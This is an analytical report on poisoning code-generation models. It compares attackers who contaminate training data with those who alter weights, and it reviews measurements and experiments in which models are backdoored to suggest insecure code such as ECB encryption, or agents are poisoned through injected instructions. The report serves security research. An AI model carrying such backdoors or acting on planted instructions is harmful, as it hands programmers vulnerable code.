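# Poisoning code-generation models: attackers who contaminate training data and attackers who alter weights

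## The two attackers and the access each one needs

A code-generation model is a language model that completes, writes or edits code. Programmers use these models as autocomplete in a code editor, through a chat page in a browser, or as coding agents, which are models connected to software that carries out their commands and file edits. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training on enormous amounts of code and text, mostly written by strangers. The finished weights are stored in ordinary computer files that people copy, modify and share.

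Someone who wants other people's software to contain security holes can attack a code-generation model through its training data or its weights. A *training-data attacker* can only add or change material that a developer may later train on. A *weight attacker* can change a model's weights, or train a model and hand it over for others to use. Researchers call both activities poisoning, and either may get a model to write insecure code or an agent to run a harmful command. The training-data attacker publishes material and then depends on the developer to collect it, keep it and train on it in a way that happens to work, whereas the weight attacker does the training, checks the result and tries again if it is poor.

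### From public code to a working assistant

Pretraining comes first and uses the most data. The developer collects text and code, mostly from the public web, and trains the model to predict each next token (a word or part of one). Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) observed in *You Autocomplete Me* that code autocompletion models almost always learn from large collections of repositories (project folders) on GitHub and similar sites. Developers may screen the repositories for quality, but the code still comes from a great many people whom nobody has vetted, and there is too much of it for anyone to read. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights would need about 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of the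 computing power available for training.

A pretrained model can continue a file but makes a poor assistant. Post-training makes it a better one, using smaller and more carefully chosen data. In the pipeline that Vassilev and colleagues describe, the model first learns from ideal answers. People then judge which of several outputs is better, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the main model is trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Agents also need records of tasks. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) calls such a record a trace, meaning a sequence of observations (a web page, a tool's output, an instruction), each paired with the action that followed. A developer can get traces from a vendor or a public repository, pay people to produce them, or record a strong "teacher" model working with websites and tools.

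Different organisations often handle data collection, training, hosting and application development, and many products are built on a small number of base models. A company that wants a coding agent may well download an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download, modify and republish), fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller data set) and connect it to tools. It may also use someone else's fine-tuned version from a public model hub without changing it. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, presents that as a practical choice now that open-weight models have become competitive on tests of agent work.

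The next stage is use. *Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) lists the steps for a web-based assistant: the programmer types a request, the browser sends it to the service, the service adds any personal instructions stored in the account, the model produces code, and the programmer, who may or may not review the code, copies it into an editor.

An outsider with no relationship to the developer can get data into pretraining by publishing code, and into an agent's post-training by controlling a web page that the teacher model visits. Suppliers have deeper access. A data vendor provides part of the post-training set, and the publisher of a base model provides the weights that everything later builds on. An insider, someone with working access at the developer, can reach whatever their job gives them access to, which may be the data, the training code, the checkpoints (saved copies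 of the weights), or all three.

### Poisoning, backdoors, triggers and two rates

Poisoning means interfering with a model's training or its weights so that the model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. A backdoor is implanted behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, and the trigger is that condition in the model's input. Boisvert and colleagues write the definition as a rule with two branches. Let *o* be what the agent observes, *t* the trigger, and a policy a rule that turns observations into probabilities over actions. The backdoored agent then follows

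- the malicious policy π†(*o*), if *o* contains *t*;
- the ordinary policy π\*(*o*), otherwise.

The attacker needs the agent's normal behavior to work as much as its malicious behavior, because people stop using an agent that fails at its ordinary tasks.

In the threat model for code completion that Schuster and colleagues describe, the attacker never supplies or changes the victim's input. The trigger is ordinary code in which a programmer has a security choice to make, such as which encryption setting to use, and the victim types it during normal work. The same study describes targeted attacks, in which the insecure suggestion appears only in files belonging to one particular project. Early work on image classifiers, by contrast, used a small patch added to pictures as the trigger, and Vassilev and colleagues accordingly write, in their chapter on predictive models, that backdoor attacks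 require control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use.

Poisoning does not require a trigger. *Poisoning Programs by Un-Repairing Code* (Improta, 2024) proposes an attack in which the model learns to answer certain ordinary requests with vulnerable code, with no special phrase to set it off. A poisoned model may therefore have no backdoor, although every backdoor is a case of poisoning in the broad sense.

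Two figures recur in almost every experiment. The poison rate is the share of the training data that the attacker controls:

poison rate = poisoned training examples ÷ all training examples

Boisvert and colleagues poisoned 200 of 4,000 traces (5%) in one set-up and 1,242 of 54,000 (2.3%) in another. The poisoning rate is much less meaningful for an attacker who alters weights. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, which covers 65 papers, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) note that some researchers count the share of training *steps* that the attacker poisons, and caution that this may not be directly comparable with a share of data.

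The attack success rate is the share of triggered tests in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Fendley and colleagues define it as an average. A success function *F* gives each test output a score from 0 (failure) to 1 (success), and for *N* tests

attack success rate = (*F*₁ + *F*₂ + … + *F*ₙ) ÷ *N*

The attack success rate depends on what *F* counts. One study may count an insecure option among several suggestions as a success, while another counts only harmful actions that an agent completes, so their percentages are not comparable. Improta's version for code divides the number of vulnerable snippets by the number of test requests that the attacker targeted, without subtracting the vulnerable snippets that a clean model would have written for the same requests. Because clean models also write some insecure code, this rate is of little use without an unpoisoned model's rate for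 comparison.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

Security researchers describe an attacker with a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. They rank the attacker's knowledge on a rough scale. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its data and design, a black-box attacker knows almost nothing, and gray-box covers the wide range in between.

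The training-data attacker and the weight attacker can share a goal. For code completion, Schuster and colleagues describe it as raising the probability that the model gives to a *bait*, an insecure but plausible-looking completion, in the trigger context. For an agent, the equivalent of a bait is a harmful action. In both cases, the attacker wants the rest of the model's behaviour to stay the same.

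Papers differ in what they assume the attacker knows. In *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data*, which covers 79 papers on attacks against code models, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2024) assume that someone who poisons data has no access to the victim model's architecture, weights, intended task or training process. Schuster and colleagues assume their attacker has the original training corpus or a similar one, which is reasonable when the corpus is public. Boisvert and colleagues assume their attacker knows an agent's public interface, meaning the form in which it receives observations and the list of actions its software accepts, but does not need the weights or the details of the training run.

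Fendley and colleagues point out that many data-poisoning papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can therefore test whether the attack works against it. Someone who uploads code to a public site can seldom do this for a commercial model. These experiments still measure how a given amount of poisoned data affects a given model, but a high success rate applies to an attacker who guessed the training procedure correctly.

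The weight attacker has access to all of the model's weights. But as Boisvert and colleagues describe, an attacker who publishes a backdoored base model may not know what data adopters will fine-tune it on or for how long, and fine-tuning might weaken the backdoor.

For code completion, Schuster and colleagues define data poisoning as modifying the training data and model poisoning as directly manipulating the model. In their account, a data poisoner adds or alters a few repositories and needs the developer to include them in the corpus. A model poisoner might control the editor plugin that hosts the model or the cloud server where it was trained. A well-meaning plugin maker can also let the attacker in by using an outside model or outsourcing the training. The researchers see particular reason to worry about weights because development teams normally trace each line of production code to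 a named programmer and a review, whereas weight files typically have no such history.

### One word for two kinds of access

Researchers in the wider literature have not kept to that distinction. Fendley and colleagues call the word "poisoning" underspecified. Some researchers use it for altering data that a victim will train on, while others use it for altering both the data and the training process and giving the victim the finished model.

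Improta's paper shows how easily an attacker who contaminates training data can become one who alters weights. It presents a single "data poisoning" attack. In the white-box version, the attacker builds a poisoned data set, then either shares it online or fine-tunes a code generator on it and shares the resulting model. An attacker who shares the data set must hope that a developer trains on it. An attacker who shares the model has already done the training and can check the model before anyone downloads it, so this attacker has weight access even though the paper calls the attack data poisoning. Sharing the model also fits neither of the formal definitions used by Fendley and colleagues. They reserve "data poisoning" for attacks in which the victim does the training, and "model poisoning" for attacks that modify the training procedure, but here the attacker does the training and uses standard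 fine-tuning on bad data.

*Kerkoporta*, a recent paper, calls its technique a poisoning methodology, but the danger it describes comes from people replacing a base model with a community fine-tune from a public hub. Whoever made the fine-tune controls its weights.

Surveys of attacks on agents blur the distinction between the two attackers in other ways. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) sensibly describes attackers by position, knowledge, goal and persistence, but it groups backdoored checkpoints, poisoned tuning examples and malicious software packages under a single supply-chain heading and assigns white-box knowledge to the whole group. That fits the publisher of a checkpoint, but it is far more knowledge than Yang and colleagues or Boisvert and colleagues would attribute to a web contributor. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) instead sorts attacks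 by the mechanism that causes the harm and treats the supply chain as a delivery channel. This is useful to a defender who watches a running agent, because a backdoor may behave the same way whichever route it took into the model, but it is less useful for working out who could have put the backdoor there.

### Sorting by what the attacker controls

This report classifies attackers by what they control, not by the name of the technique. A training-data attacker controls only part of what goes into training, and somebody else runs it. An attacker who runs the training, can write to the weights, or hands over the finished model is a weight attacker, even when the only unusual thing about the training was the data.

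Under this rule, the attacker in *environment poisoning*, a technique Boisvert and colleagues describe, is a training-data attacker, even though the technique is prompt injection, which is ordinarily used against a model in use. The attacker plants hidden instructions on a web page or in a tool's output. A teacher model that meets them during data collection does something harmful, the harmful trace goes into the fine-tuning set, and the student model learns from it. The attacker thus controls a small part of someone else's training data without ever seeing the data set. Boisvert and colleagues also test backdoored base models, which belong with the attacker who alters weights. In those experiments, poisoned data made up 25% or 50% of the mix that produced the base model. An outsider could not realistically reach such rates, but someone who assembles the training set alone could.

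The survey by Yang and colleagues is a harder test of the two-attacker division because it uses its own categories for the poisoning of code models: data poisoning, prompt-instruction poisoning, model poisoning during fine-tuning and model poisoning during pretraining. Most of these fit the division. Data poisoning belongs to the training-data attacker, and both kinds of model poisoning belong to the weight attacker because they involve control of the training process.

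Prompt-instruction poisoning is harder to assign to one of the two attackers. Yang and colleagues describe it as putting poisoned material into a model's "prompt-instruction module" through instruction prompts that third-party developers supply, and they report success with a poisoned portion of only 1%. A percentage like that makes sense for instructions in a training set, and whoever supplies those is a training-data attacker. Instructions that the model only reads during use involve no training. The category therefore needs splitting, and each experiment can be classified only from its details.

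Yang and colleagues also hold that data poisoning is practical only if it stays below 5% of the victim's training set, and they criticise earlier experiments that used 5–20% and 5–12%. The criticism is fair, but a fixed percentage is a poor measure of realism because a realistic limit depends on which data the attacker can reach. On a fine-tuning set of 4,000 examples, 5% is 200 examples, which a vendor could plausibly deliver. On a pretraining corpus of 11 trillion tokens, it is 550 billion tokens.

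The survey's other main division, by the attacker's objective, works less well. Yang and colleagues classify the attack of Schuster and colleagues under "availability", which covers attacks that damage a model's usability, but put similar attacks that also produce unsafe code under "integrity". They explain that the trigger is natural in one case and unnatural in the other. NIST defines an availability attack as one that disrupts people's access to a working system, and an integrity attack as one that makes the system produce what the attacker wants. A model that confidently recommends a weak encryption setting is still working, so NIST would count this as an integrity violation. Classifying by objective therefore puts the same experiment in different categories in the two reference works. Classifying by what the attacker controls keeps both versions of the attack, one through data and one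 through weights, in the categories that Schuster and colleagues gave them.

NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, ties each class of attack to a capability. Data poisoning uses *training data control*, the ability to insert or modify training samples. Model poisoning uses *model control*, the ability to modify the model's parameters.

For generative models, model control includes access through public fine-tuning services, where a customer uploads examples and the provider does the training. A malicious customer who then offers the model to other people, perhaps inside a coding product, is a weight attacker. This customer might look like a data supplier because they never handle the weights, but they choose the entire fine-tuning set, get a changed model back and can test it as much as they like. If the customer keeps the model for private use, there is no third-party victim, and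 the case is misuse of the service, which is a separate subject.

Another is *source code control*, which the taxonomy lists as a separate capability for predictive models. It covers changes to the training program or its libraries, and is especially relevant when a developer outsources training. Whoever controls the training program decides what the weights become, so under the rule this is weight access. Vassilev and colleagues also use "model poisoning" for malicious code that a supplier adds to a model. If that code only comes in the same download and runs when someone opens the file, the weights may be clean, and the attack is conventional malware.

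The taxonomy's broad use of "poisoning" also makes it unclear which attacker one of its claims concerns. Vassilev and colleagues write that poisoning attacks are hard to mount in the real world because they require adversarial control over the training process. This accurately describes the obstacle for a weight attacker who wants to alter a developer's own model, but not for a web contributor, who controls no part of the process and only needs material to be collected. Elsewhere, they say that an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public data sets used for training. The two statements are compatible if the first is about weight attackers and the second is about data attackers.

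### Five positions

Attackers in the same category can hold quite different positions, and the table lists five. The entries for the web contributor, the data supplier and the checkpoint publisher follow the threat models of Boisvert and colleagues and of Schuster and colleagues. The entries for the provider and the insider are partly inferred from what such jobs involve.

| Position | Kind of attacker | Can change | Can see | Can test the result before release? |
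|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web contributor | Training-data | Own public code and pages, which a developer may or may not collect | Public data sets and published accounts of training; not the developer's filters or training run | Only on a stand-in model |
| Supplier of fine-tuning data | Training-data | The examples in the delivery | The required format and the delivered examples; usually not the rest of the data or the training settings | Only on a stand-in, though a close one if the base model is public |
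| Publisher of a modified checkpoint | Weight | Every weight, by any training method | The whole model; not what adopters do with it later | Yes, on the exact file, but not after adopters fine-tune it |
| Hosting or training provider | Weight | The stored weights; for a training provider, also the training program | The customer's model and, during training, the customer's data | Yes, on the customer's own model |
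| Insider | Depends on the job | Data and filters, or training code and checkpoints, or both | Internal data, filters and tests, as far as the job allows | Yes with access to checkpoints; otherwise only if the job includes seeing test results |

The two attackers differ most in the last column. A web contributor can train a small model at home on poisoned files to test the attack, but the developer's model will differ in size, data and training, and the contributor learns the outcome only after release, if at all. A checkpoint publisher can test each altered model before uploading it, so they can discard a dozen failures and upload the one that worked.

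The insider's row can fall under either label, depending on what the employee can change. An employee who can only edit the training set is a training-data attacker under the rule, but is far better equipped than any outsider because they can see the filters and can remove data as well as add it. Fendley and colleagues note that hardly any research has looked at poisoning by deletion. An employee who can overwrite a checkpoint is a weight attacker and doesn't need access to the filters or the training data.

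### Attacks at the time of use

A coding model with clean training data and untouched weights can still produce harmful code, because an attacker may interfere while someone is using it. In prompt injection, which Vassilev and colleagues classify separately from poisoning, the attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page or a document. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, study assistants whose maker has put hostile instructions into the hidden setup text. They call this a "backdoor", but their attacker has no control over the underlying model's training data, training process or parameters. Ryu and colleagues examine a criminal who has taken over a programmer's account or slipped a malicious extension into the browser, and they assume this attacker cannot modify training data or weights. Such attacks may be easier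 to carry out, and Ryu and colleagues argue that theirs is more realistic than poisoning. However, these attacks fall outside the comparison between training-data attackers and weight attackers because they don't change the model. Once the hostile text, extension or intruder is removed, the same weights give the same answers as before.

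## Measurements of what outsiders can get into training data

Before a training-data attacker's material can affect a model, a developer has to collect it, keep it and train on it. Most poisoning experiments begin after these steps. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) note that a large literature assumes the attacker can modify a training set. Research on code often makes the same assumption. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) assume that an attacker can plant code in public repositories and inflate the repositories' popularity so that the code enters a training set. They cite other papers to support this assumption but do not measure any of these steps themselves.

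### Collection: expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Carlini and colleagues asked whether an attacker could be sure of reaching a particular data set, without guessing which parts of the web somebody will collect. They studied ten image data sets released between 2010 and 2022, three of faces labelled with names and seven of images paired with captions. Maintainers of such data sets seldom distribute the images themselves, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. They publish a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the images from the original sites, perhaps years later. Whoever controls a site by then decides what the user gets. If a domain registration has lapsed, a stranger can sometimes take over an address already on the list. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different content at the same address.

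The researchers looked up every domain on the lists. The share of images on expired domains ranged from 0.29% in LAION-2B-en, which lists 2.3 billion images, to 6.48% in PubFig, the oldest and smallest of the ten data sets. Only some of those domains were for sale. According to the paper's table, a buyer with $1,000 could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in the least exposed set and at least 0.61% in the most exposed (the paper's text gives a range of 0.02% to 0.79%). COYO-700M came out while the researchers were writing, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total. Its makers had taken nearly a year to collect it, and some registrations ran out in that time.

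An expired domain is useful to an attacker only if people still download the data set that lists its images. To check, the researchers bought six domains from each data set, returned an error to every image request, and logged who made the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading the data set only if the visitor requested nearly all the listed images on those domains and little else. By this strict test, they saw more than 800 downloads in six months. They also searched two of the data sets, CC3M and LAION-400M, for domains where both the owner and the images had changed, which could be a sign that someone had already carried out the attack. They found no malicious case. The closest match was a domain reseller who answered every image request with an advertisement.

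Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because many text data sets use periodic snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. Volunteers revert a lot of vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken before the correction keeps the bad version permanently. Carlini and colleagues used the public edit history, without editing anything, to estimate that malicious edits could have got into 6.5% of the English articles in a snapshot. That estimate ignores obstacles such as blocked accounts and limits on editing speed, and the researchers don't expect anyone to reach it. Estimates for 35 other language editions ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of them were higher than the English figure.

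Maintainers of six of the ten image data sets (CC3M, Conceptual 12M and four LAION sets) responded by publishing cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from each file's contents. If a file changes, its hash no longer matches and the user's software can discard the file. The researchers added this check as an option in the most widely used download tool. Hashes stop split-view poisoning completely, but checking them also rejects files with harmless changes. Of CC3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million still matched, mostly because sites had resized or re-encoded the rest. LAION-400M's maintainers left the check optional for that reason. Three more large data sets appeared after the paper first came out, all without hashes. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the snapshot problem. Carlini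 and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back so that trusted editors' corrections could be included, but they do not report that Wikipedia adopted either.

### Curation: following a comment through the filters

A file that a crawler has picked up still has to get through the developer's cleaning. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, criticise earlier work, including that of Carlini and colleagues, for not examining this step and for its choice of sources. Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus, whereas 97% of the documents available for it come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. An attack on Wikipedia therefore provides little evidence about most of the data.

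Their own study concerns text that outsiders can add to other people's web pages, chiefly reader comments. They estimate what they call poison inclusion, the probability that a piece of added text ends up in the finished corpus, by multiplying three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page accepts the text) × P(crawler and text extraction keep it) × P(filters keep the page)

Each probability after the first applies only to pages that passed the previous step. The researchers searched 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release for comment sections. They replaced existing comments in the stored copies with their own question-and-answer text, which averaged about 38 words, and posted nothing on live websites. They then ran the pages through the extraction program and filters used for Dolma 3.

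| Step | Share of remaining pages that pass |
|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| Comment survives the conversion from web page to plain text | 71.9% |
| Page passes rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% |
| Page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

The filters accounted for most of the removals. Only 5.5% of the pages on which the comment reached plain text remained at the end. The planted text had little to do with this, since pages with their original comments passed at a rate of 7.2%, which Graf and colleagues do not consider a significant difference. The filters score a page as a whole, so whether a short comment survives depends mostly on the article above it. This probably also explains why survival did not improve significantly when the researchers had a language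 model revise the comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters.

The 0.13% figure probably overestimates what a stranger could achieve. The first step counts pages that have comments, but many of those pages don't accept comments from everyone. In a separate count in the paper's appendix, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment sections (23%) had a form that worked without an account. Applying that share would lower the estimate to about 0.03%. This correction is rough because some attackers would register, and because the appendix lists more pages with comments than the main sample has pages of any kind. Moderators and spam blockers would lower the figure further, though Graf and colleagues acknowledge that these protections can't be seen in stored copies of pages.

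They also compare 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% and conclude that comments could affect a larger share of the corpus than Wikipedia makes up. But Wikipedia's figure is a share of the finished corpus, whereas 0.13% is the chance of success for each crawled page the attacker tries, so an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to affect 0.13% of them. Both figures also count documents, and a 38-word comment takes up much less of a document than an encyclopedia article does. The comparison does support their more general point that crawlers encounter text from outsiders on ordinary pages all over the web.

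Advertisements did not give attackers a way to insert text into training data. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 stored pages and found no text advertisements. Nearly all the slots were empty, because advertising networks fill them only when a browser runs the page's program code, which Common Crawl's software does not do. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most slots filled, but usually inside a sealed frame whose contents do not become part of the page's text. The few slots that produced text contained automatic topic suggestions or stray program code, and nothing written by an advertiser.

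Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose. The researchers tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on pages that had already passed every filter. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, a trigger phrase in only 6.7%, and strings of random characters in 1.2%. Rewriting may therefore protect better against backdoors that depend on an odd phrase than against poisoning that has no trigger. The study did not test rewriting on program code, where an insecure function might well survive.

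All these estimates come from one English-language pipeline. Graf and colleagues chose it because its tools are public, and they warn that crawlers and filters at the major AI companies may work differently. The comments were also ordinary prose, whereas code usually reaches a training set by another route.

### How open code corpora choose their files

The best-documented code corpora come from BigCode, an open research collaboration led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow. Kocetkov, Li and colleagues released the first version of The Stack in 2022. They collected public GitHub repositories, kept files under permissive licences (those that allow reuse with few conditions), and removed near-duplicates. Removing near-duplicates noticeably improved the models they trained on the data. Programmers could ask to have their code removed. For The Stack v2, in 2024, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues used Software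 Heritage, a public archive of source code, and also included files for which they found no licence. They filtered out machine-generated files, files with extremely long lines and files with little readable text.

None of these criteria was meant as a security check. A licence is a legal statement that the uploader attaches. Removing duplicates limits how often a file can appear but does not check whether the file is safe. The quality rules concern a file's form, and insecure code can be tidy. However, The Stack v2 is largely protected from the kind of substitution that Carlini and colleagues found in image data sets. It refers to files by Software Heritage identifiers, which are computed from the files' contents, so someone who later takes over a repository cannot swap in a different file under the old identifier. The identifiers do not protect against anything harmful that was already in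 the archive at the time of selection.

Filtering by popularity looks like a better barrier, because an attacker controls what a repository contains but not whether other people like it. Corpus builders could keep only repositories with enough stars, which GitHub users give to show approval. Ben Allal, Li and colleagues at BigCode tried this in 2023 for SantaCoder, a model with 1.1 billion weights. Training only on repositories with at least five stars made the model significantly worse at writing code, and they left the filter out of the final version. A developer who used it for security would therefore have to accept some loss of quality.

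GitHub stars can also be bought. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched GitHub's public activity records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns: accounts that gave a single star and did almost nothing else, and groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same repositories within the same 30-day windows, as a seller's accounts would when filling orders. It found about 6.0 million suspected fake stars. Many had gone to well-known projects that had probably not bought them, perhaps because sellers wanted their accounts to look normal. The researchers therefore looked for repositories with a sudden spike in which most of the stars were fake, and found 18,617.

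The researchers could not confirm individual purchases, but two checks suggest that the method works reasonably well. It flagged 688 of the 847 repositories (81%) in a malware campaign that other investigators had documented. By January 2025, 90.42% of the 18,617 repositories it flagged had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5.03% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars.

Fake stars never made up more than about 1% of all stars in a month, but they were much more common among repositories that were suddenly gaining attention. In July 2024, 16.66% of the repositories that received 50 or more stars had apparently run a fake-star campaign. Recent popularity was therefore an unreliable sign of trustworthiness for anyone building a training corpus at the time.

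He and colleagues did not measure whether these repositories ended up in training data. Most seem to have been traps for people, offering malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. Of these repositories, 83.90% were active for less than ten days, so a corpus builder who collected code a few months later would have missed many of them. The researchers found only a small portion of the deleted repositories in World of Code, a large research archive of public code. World of Code is not a training corpus, but it tries to collect public code broadly, so its coverage gives some idea of how easily a short-lived repository can escape collection.

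Few of the 18,617 repositories showed signs of popularity that are harder to fake than stars. Only 78 appeared in the archive of GitHub's page of trending projects, although that archive covers just five programming languages. Another 229 had links to published software packages, and 70% of those packages had no other open-source package depending on them. Use by other programmers therefore looks like a sounder criterion than stars, though a corpus limited to widely used packages would exclude most of the code on GitHub. The study can't be used to judge a low star threshold like the one tested for SantaCoder, because it excluded repositories with fewer than 50 suspected fake stars.

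### Training: corpora that outsiders cannot inspect

Anyone can search an open corpus for a suspicious file, but the companies behind the most widely used coding models do not allow such searches of their training data. In 2021, OpenAI reported that it had started with 54 million public GitHub repositories to train Codex, its first dedicated code model, and had 159 gigabytes of Python left after filtering. Its technical report on GPT-4, two years later, gave no details of how it had built the data set. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 lists broad categories, including public web data, non-public data from third parties, and data from contractors and consenting users. These descriptions don't identify repositories or explain the filters in enough detail for anyone to reproduce them.

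An outsider therefore cannot check a commercial model's training data as Graf and colleagues checked Dolma 3. Questioning the finished model is less reliable, because a model may have trained on a file without being able to repeat it, and a chatbot that does repeat it may have just found it through a web search. The developer could find out whether the file was included by searching its own data.

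Graf and colleagues tested whether comment-like text affects a model that trains on it. They pretrained small models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, on web text from Dolma 3 mixed with short passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often each model gave a statement favouring the preferred company a higher probability than the same statement with the names swapped. When the planted passages made up 0.1% of the training tokens, the largest model favoured the attacker's company in 71.5% of cases, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean assistant data, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. The largest models lost more of the effect than the smallest ones did. The researchers put the passages directly into the training data, so they did not test whether such text would get through collection and filtering.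 They also measured preferences between companies, not whether a model writes insecure code.

### Declared campaigns

In January 2026, Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a project started the week before that openly tries to contaminate AI training data. Its organisers want AI companies' web crawlers to collect material that will damage their models, including faulty code. A source told The Register that people at major US AI companies were behind it. The organisers say they want to sabotage models in general, whereas Schuster and colleagues studied attacks that make models give targeted insecure suggestions. Both kinds of attack need crawlers to collect the material and filters to miss it, and it was not yet clear whether Poison Fountain's material would be collected or how easily filters would remove it.

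A Reddit group about poisoning AI systems, r/poison, gained 46,000 followers between its creation in January and the middle of August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026). None of the coverage includes a measured change in a trained model. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes damage as possible if future models learn from enough bad material. AdNews reports an apparent success, in which DuckDuckGo's AI search summary told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies. But search summaries normally draw on pages retrieved at the time of the request, so the false claim could have appeared without any model having trained on it.

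*Poisoning AI Training Data*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, quotes someone who spent 20 minutes on a web page declaring himself the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, citing a championship that does not exist. Google's Gemini app was repeating the claim less than 24 hours later. Gemini had almost certainly read the page through live search rather than learned the claim in training, since 24 hours is far too short for a developer to collect the page, filter it and train a new model.

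## Experiments that add poisoned files to a code model's training set

Schuster and colleagues tested both attacks in one study, using files that contained insecure code. For the training-data attack, they mixed the files into a corpus of public code and trained a model on all of it. For the weight attack, they fine-tuned a trained model on the files alone. Because the files were much the same in both cases, the results give some idea of how much an attacker gains by controlling the training.

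The researchers attacked two models that complete Python code. One used the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with over 100 million weights. The other was a reconstruction of Pythia, an older design that Microsoft had built into a code editor. Both were trained on 2,800 popular GitHub repositories.

The researchers tried to make the model suggest an insecure option first for three security choices: the encryption mode, the protocol version for a secure connection, and the number of rounds for turning a password into an encryption key. The insecure encryption mode was ECB, which encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks still match after encryption. Programmers already make these mistakes, and a bad suggestion would not look strange.

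The untargeted attack was aimed at everyone who has to choose between the safe option and the insecure one. The targeted attack was aimed at a single project, so the researchers taught the model to associate the insecure option with something distinctive in that project's files and the safe option with everything else.

The researchers measured success by inserting security choices into real files that the models had not trained on and counting how often the insecure option came first. The list of suggestions was short because the simulated editor offered only those that could go in that position. Before any attack, ECB was already among GPT-2's top five suggestions in every test file, so only a move into first place is good evidence that an attack worked.

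The study appeared as a preprint in 2020 and at the USENIX Security conference in 2021. The table gives the share of test files in which ECB was GPT-2's top suggestion after each attack. Before the attacks, that share was 0% in every row.

| Attack on GPT-2 | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, weights changed | 75.3% | 100% |
| Untargeted, files added to the training data | 16.2% | 100% |
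| Targeted, weights changed: target projects | 60.2% | 73.6% |
| Targeted, weights changed: other projects | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Targeted, files added: target projects | 54.9% | 49.5% |
| Targeted, files added: other projects | 23.1% | 22.0% |

The success rate of the untargeted attack through training data rose from 16.2% to 100% between the versions, which used somewhat different corpora and poisoned files. The same team's result for the same attack changed so much that the figures are poor evidence of how often the attack would work, though they are good evidence that it can.

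Adding files usually had a weaker effect than changing the weights. In the published version of the paper, the untargeted attack made GPT-2 suggest the old protocol version first in 93.0% of files when the attacker changed the weights and 90.5% when the attacker added files. For the password setting, the figures were 100% and 77.4%. The gap was wider in the targeted attacks, where changing the weights worked in 70–74% of files in the target projects and adding files worked in 38–50%.

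The training-data attacker was also much worse at confining the attack to the targeted project. The model ranked the insecure option first in 22–25% of files from other projects, compared with at most 0.8% under the weight attack. An attacker trying to harm one company would therefore have exposed many other programmers to the same insecure suggestion, and any of them might have noticed it. The training-data attacker did worse despite having more material. The published targeted attack on GPT-2 used 6,000 poisoned files for each project, while the weight attack used at most 2,400.

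A likely reason is that the weight attack trained GPT-2 only on the poisoned files, for several passes, while the data attack trained it for one pass on the whole corpus, of which the poisoned files were a small part.

Changing the weights tended to work better than adding files in these experiments, but Pythia's results included at least one exception. For the protocol version, changing the weights worked far better in the untargeted attack (92.7% against 39.5%), but adding files worked better in the targeted one (96.7% against 58.2%). The researchers tested the data attack on only some of the projects, which may explain part of the reversal. Neither untargeted attack got Pythia to put ECB first in more than 0.1% of files.

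### What happened to accuracy

A poisoned model might reveal the attack if it becomes worse at ordinary work. The standard test was whether the model's top five suggestions included the completion a programmer had actually chosen. In the preprint by Schuster and colleagues, changing GPT-2's weights lowered this accuracy from 92.6% to between 91% and 92%. The published version's figures are nearly the same. Adding files to the training data did not lower accuracy, and the models poisoned this way scored 92.6–92.9%.

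This apparent advantage for the training-data attacker comes from the training method. As Schuster and colleagues point out, a weight attacker who has the original corpus can add the poisoned files and retrain the model from scratch. Retraining avoids the loss of accuracy but makes the attack somewhat less effective. The procedure is the same as in the data attack, except that the attacker runs the training. A weight attacker with the corpus can therefore use whichever method works better.

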